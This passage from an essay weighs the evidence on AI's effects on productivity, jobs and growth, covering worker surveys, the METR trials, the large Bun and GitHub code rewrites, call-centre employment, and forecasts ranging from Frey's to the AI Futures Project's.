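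In a May 2026 Gallup survey, 65 percent of employees whose organisations had adopted AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. About half of employees work for such organisations, so the 14 percent amounts to roughly 7 percent of all employees. This is a demanding measure, because it excludes people who merely agreed and requires employees to judge a whole organisation. Even so, few people who had seen a factory adopt unit drive would have hesitated to strongly agree that it had transformed how work got done there.

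Employees whose managers actively supported AI were 8.7 times as likely to strongly agree that AI had changed how work gets done. Gallup sees this as a reason to equip managers to support AI use. But managers may also be more supportive where the tools already work well, so a firm that trained all its managers shouldn't expect an effect nearly that large.

### Workplace trials

People can badly misjudge how much time a tool saves them, so experiments are useful. In early 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after finishing they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

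If workers in general overestimate the time AI saves them as much as those programmers did, the 53 minutes a week could be no saving at all. They probably don't, because the programmers were experts in their own code, which left less for AI to add, and they used tools that are now nearly two years old.

METR's attempt to repeat the trial with newer tools suggested a speedup instead of a slowdown. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) reported that programmers from the first trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less. Chance could explain either result. METR also thought both estimates were too low, because 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those were presumably the tasks where it helped most.

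The trial partly failed because programmers turned down paid work that they would have had to do without AI. These programmers have largely stopped working without it, and their refusals are better evidence for the third measurement than an accurate estimate of their speed would have been.

Office work has changed less. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, some of whom got an AI assistant built into their email, meeting and writing software. Those who used it spent about two hours a week less on email, but the researchers detected no change in which tasks people did. The trial may understate what AI could do if a whole firm adopted it, because an individual worker can use it to answer email faster but can't abolish a meeting or redesign a department.

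The gains are clearer when the work is standardised. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, cites a large study of customer-support agents, whose productivity rose by about 14 percent on average with an AI assistant. Novices gained much more than that, and the most experienced agents gained little.

### Two large rewrites

The most dramatic examples of 2026 come from rewriting programs in another programming language. Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, more than anyone could read carefully.

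GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, the rewrite took about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team. He put the cost of the AI at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two to do the same work.

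These projects show that a few people can now do certain very large jobs quickly, but they can't be used to estimate how much faster ordinary work has become, even in software. A rewrite starts with a program that already does the right thing, so engineers can run the old and new versions on the same tests and compare the results. Most programmers spend much of their time working out what the program should do. Both companies also had a reason to publicise a success, since Anthropic bought Bun in 2025 and GitHub sells Copilot. A firm whose rewrite went wrong would be much less likely to write about it.

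Managers used to avoid rewrites because they were slow and risky, so without AI GitHub might have kept the old program. In that case, AI made the rewrite worthwhile rather than saving anyone a year of work. That may be more important in the long run, but it is a different kind of gain.

Only about one in a hundred American workers is a software developer. Even if all developers had completely reorganised their work, most people's working days would be much the same.

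### Jobs

Few firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ. In a Census Bureau survey conducted between November 2025 and February 2026 and cited by Tabarrok, 95.7 percent of firms reported no change in employment due to AI over the previous six months, while 2.3 percent said AI had increased it and 2.0 percent said AI had reduced it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

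In the Census figures, each firm counts once, so a café that hires a waiter cancels out a bank that closes a department. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also found that firms that used AI in more functions were more likely to report job cuts, as were those that had invested more in it. This hints that job cuts may become more common as firms use AI more.

**Young workers.** An average over all jobs could hide losses among beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to look for such losses. The researchers sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could in principle do. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to those in less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations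 held steady or grew. The pattern remained when the researchers compared workers within the same firm, which rules out the possibility that it arose only because exposed occupations were in struggling companies.

The main objection is that employers were already advertising fewer software jobs by the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. When a firm stops hiring, its youngest age group shrinks first, because nobody replaces the workers who get older or leave. Comparing workers within a firm doesn't fully answer the objection, because a firm can stop hiring programmers while still hiring warehouse staff.

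Exposure scores are also an imperfect guide to who uses AI. Bick and colleagues found that the usual scores explain only 5 to 53 percent of the differences between occupations in how many workers use it. Clerical workers, for example, use it less than their scores predict. Young people may well have lost jobs to AI in some occupations, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A comparison based on measured use would be more convincing, as would a gap that kept widening after overall hiring had recovered.

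In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard first surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and programmers, and found that employers' restrictions or a lack of training held many back. Their *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked workers' use of AI to their pay by combining surveys of 25,000 workers from 2023 and 2024 with government records. Users reported saving 2.8 percent of their time on average. The study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and its estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent.

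This design is stronger than asking executives for their impressions. But the data end in 2024, before firms could give AI agents long tasks, and Danish employers may have responded differently from American ones.

If AI is replacing people anywhere, call centres are a likely place. Revelio Labs, a company that analyses workforce data, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call-centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

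Growth in the Philippines, where the industry is a major employer, seems to contradict this. *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026) cites the country's trade association as saying that contact centres and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Both reports can be true, because companies that cut staff in rich countries may be moving some of the remaining work to Manila. The association also counts jobs that involve no calls, such as bookkeeping, and has an interest in reporting growth. A fall of about 5 percent in nearly three years is noticeable for an industry that had grown for over a decade, but it isn't a collapse.

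### From tasks to national output

Economists have a simple way to turn gains on particular tasks into a gain for the whole economy:

gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

When AI makes a task cheaper, the economy saves in proportion to that task's share of total costs. If AI makes tasks that account for a tenth of those costs 20 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for about 2 percent less.

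The best-known low estimate is in Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that about 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years. Trials suggested that AI reduces labour costs by about 27 percent, and labour makes up a little over half of the cost of a task.

- Share of tasks affected: 20 percent × 23 percent = 4.6 percent
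- Saving on their total cost: about 14.4 percent
- Gain in productivity: 4.6 percent × 14.4 percent = 0.66 percent over ten years

On a high estimate, AI instead affects half of all tasks and saves 25 percent of their cost. The gain is then 12.5 percent over ten years, or about 1.2 percentage points a year. That is close to the top of the range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel obtained in 2024 with the same kind of calculation.

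The formula is sound for small changes, so nearly all the disagreement is about its inputs. Acemoglu's inputs now look low. Workers already say they use generative AI in 6.3 percent of their hours, more than the share of tasks he expected it to affect by the mid-2030s, although hours and tasks aren't quite the same. The formula also leaves out new products and any faster research, where AI could matter most. Nor does it include how people use the time they save, which doesn't raise output if they spend it on a break.

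The worker survey allows a rough check. In 2024 Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that saving 1.4 percent of work hours could raise productivity by 1.1 percent. At that ratio, the 2.2 percent of hours that workers now report saving would raise productivity by about 1.7 percent, or about half a percentage point a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expect about the same yearly gain, with productivity rising 1.4 percent over the next three years.

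An extra half a percentage point of productivity growth a year would be valuable but hard to detect in the data. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Frey prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. It shows growth of only 0.2 percent over the year. The gap between the two figures is about three times the half-point effect. Measured productivity may also be in the early dip of the J-curve.

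Total output is even less helpful, because building data centres raises it whether or not anybody gets more work done with them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman separated the effect of construction from that of productivity. He estimated that the building boom had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The figure is small for so much spending because most of the money goes on imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $70 million of that buys foreign chips, only $30 million counts towards American output. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". AI's contribution to recent GDP growth therefore probably comes from the building boom rather than from more productive workers.

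### What would count against each forecast

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, expects AI to do less for productivity than computers did. Computers mostly made it faster to calculate and to find things, he argues, and a spreadsheet doesn't invent arithmetic. AI produces finished-looking work that may be wrong in plausible ways, so somebody who knows the subject has to check it:

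net time saved = time saved on drafting − time spent on checking

Suppose a memo takes an hour to write without AI, and AI drafts it in 10 minutes. If checking the draft takes 15 minutes, the writer saves 35. If the document is a legal brief and checking every citation takes 45 minutes, the lawyer saves 5. Lawyers can skip the check, but Frey gives the example of Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York law firm that filed a motion with invented citations, which opposing counsel caught.

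He also worries that firms will stop training the juniors who would later do the checking. A little experimental evidence supports this. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar set of tools. Those who could use AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 50 percent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others.

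Frey is right that checking takes time, and most surveys of time saved probably undercount it. It is less clear that checking will continue to take as long. The Bun and GitHub rewrites went quickly because machines could do much of the checking, and companies have a strong incentive to make other work checkable by machine. His forecast would be wrong if American output per hour grew by more than 3 percent a year for longer than it did around 2000, led by the sectors that use AI most. An earlier sign against his forecast would be lawyers or accountants spending less time reviewing each case while independent audits found no more errors than before.

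Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are more optimistic about the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast its effects are felt. This develops a 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor called AI a "normal technology". Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they meant it was comparable to electricity or the car, not that it was unimportant. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that can be checked and on open-ended work.

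The evidence on work so far fits well with the view that AI's effect depends on how people and firms adopt it, not only on what it can do. People with the same task and the same tools available often differ in whether they use AI at all, and a lack of capability can't explain that. But the view would also fit almost any delay, or a fast change that followed a reorganisation. It is easier to test if it implies that firms can't get large gains without redesigning their work, and that redesign takes years. Evidence would then count against it if ordinary firms in several industries doubled their output per worker within two or three years of buying a new AI system, with the same managers and much the same procedures.

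The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", expects AI to break the historical pattern because AI can do AI research. If AI takes over all of that research, each system could help build a better one, and the result might be able to do most jobs before firms adapt. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

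That is the right kind of evidence, though it is limited to one company's research. Experiments also need computing power, which may limit progress no matter how many automated researchers there are. And even if a system could do every job, hospitals, courts, customers and others would still have to allow it to.

Their forecast is the easiest of these to test because its date is so close. If no one has deliberately slowed down and the leading laboratories still depend on their best human researchers at the end of 2027, the main prediction will have failed. The other prediction is harder to refute, since an event with a 50 percent chance often doesn't happen. It would also help to define now what a substantial slowdown is. Otherwise people could end up arguing about whether a six-month delay was long enough to count, instead of about the forecast.

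Anthropic's growth scenarios of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent a year cover the whole range of opinion. An economy would double in about 29, 13 and 5 years at those rates. Under the task formula, the high estimate above, in which AI affects half of all tasks, produces a total gain of 12.5 percent, less than a single year of growth in the fastest scenario. The fastest scenario therefore can't come from making today's work cheaper. It needs AI to speed up research and production again every year, in factories as well as offices. It would be hard to defend if the physical economy (housing, power stations, machinery) were still growing at its usual rate several years after AI had taken over the research.

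Growth of 5.4 percent is less extreme but still very high. After ten years, the economy would be about a third larger than if it had grown at 2.4 percent. The formula gives roughly the same gain if AI halves the cost of two-thirds of all tasks. One year of such growth wouldn't confirm the prediction, since the American economy grew faster than 5.4 percent in 2021 while recovering from the pandemic. Several years of growth near 2 percent, with AI already in most workplaces, would be strong evidence against it.

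The 2.4 percent scenario is the hardest to test because it is close to the growth the United States had in the 2010s without generative AI. If growth is 2.4 percent, AI may have offset a loss of half a percentage point from an ageing workforce, or it may have added nothing. Researchers could determine which happened only by comparing firms or industries that used AI to different degrees.
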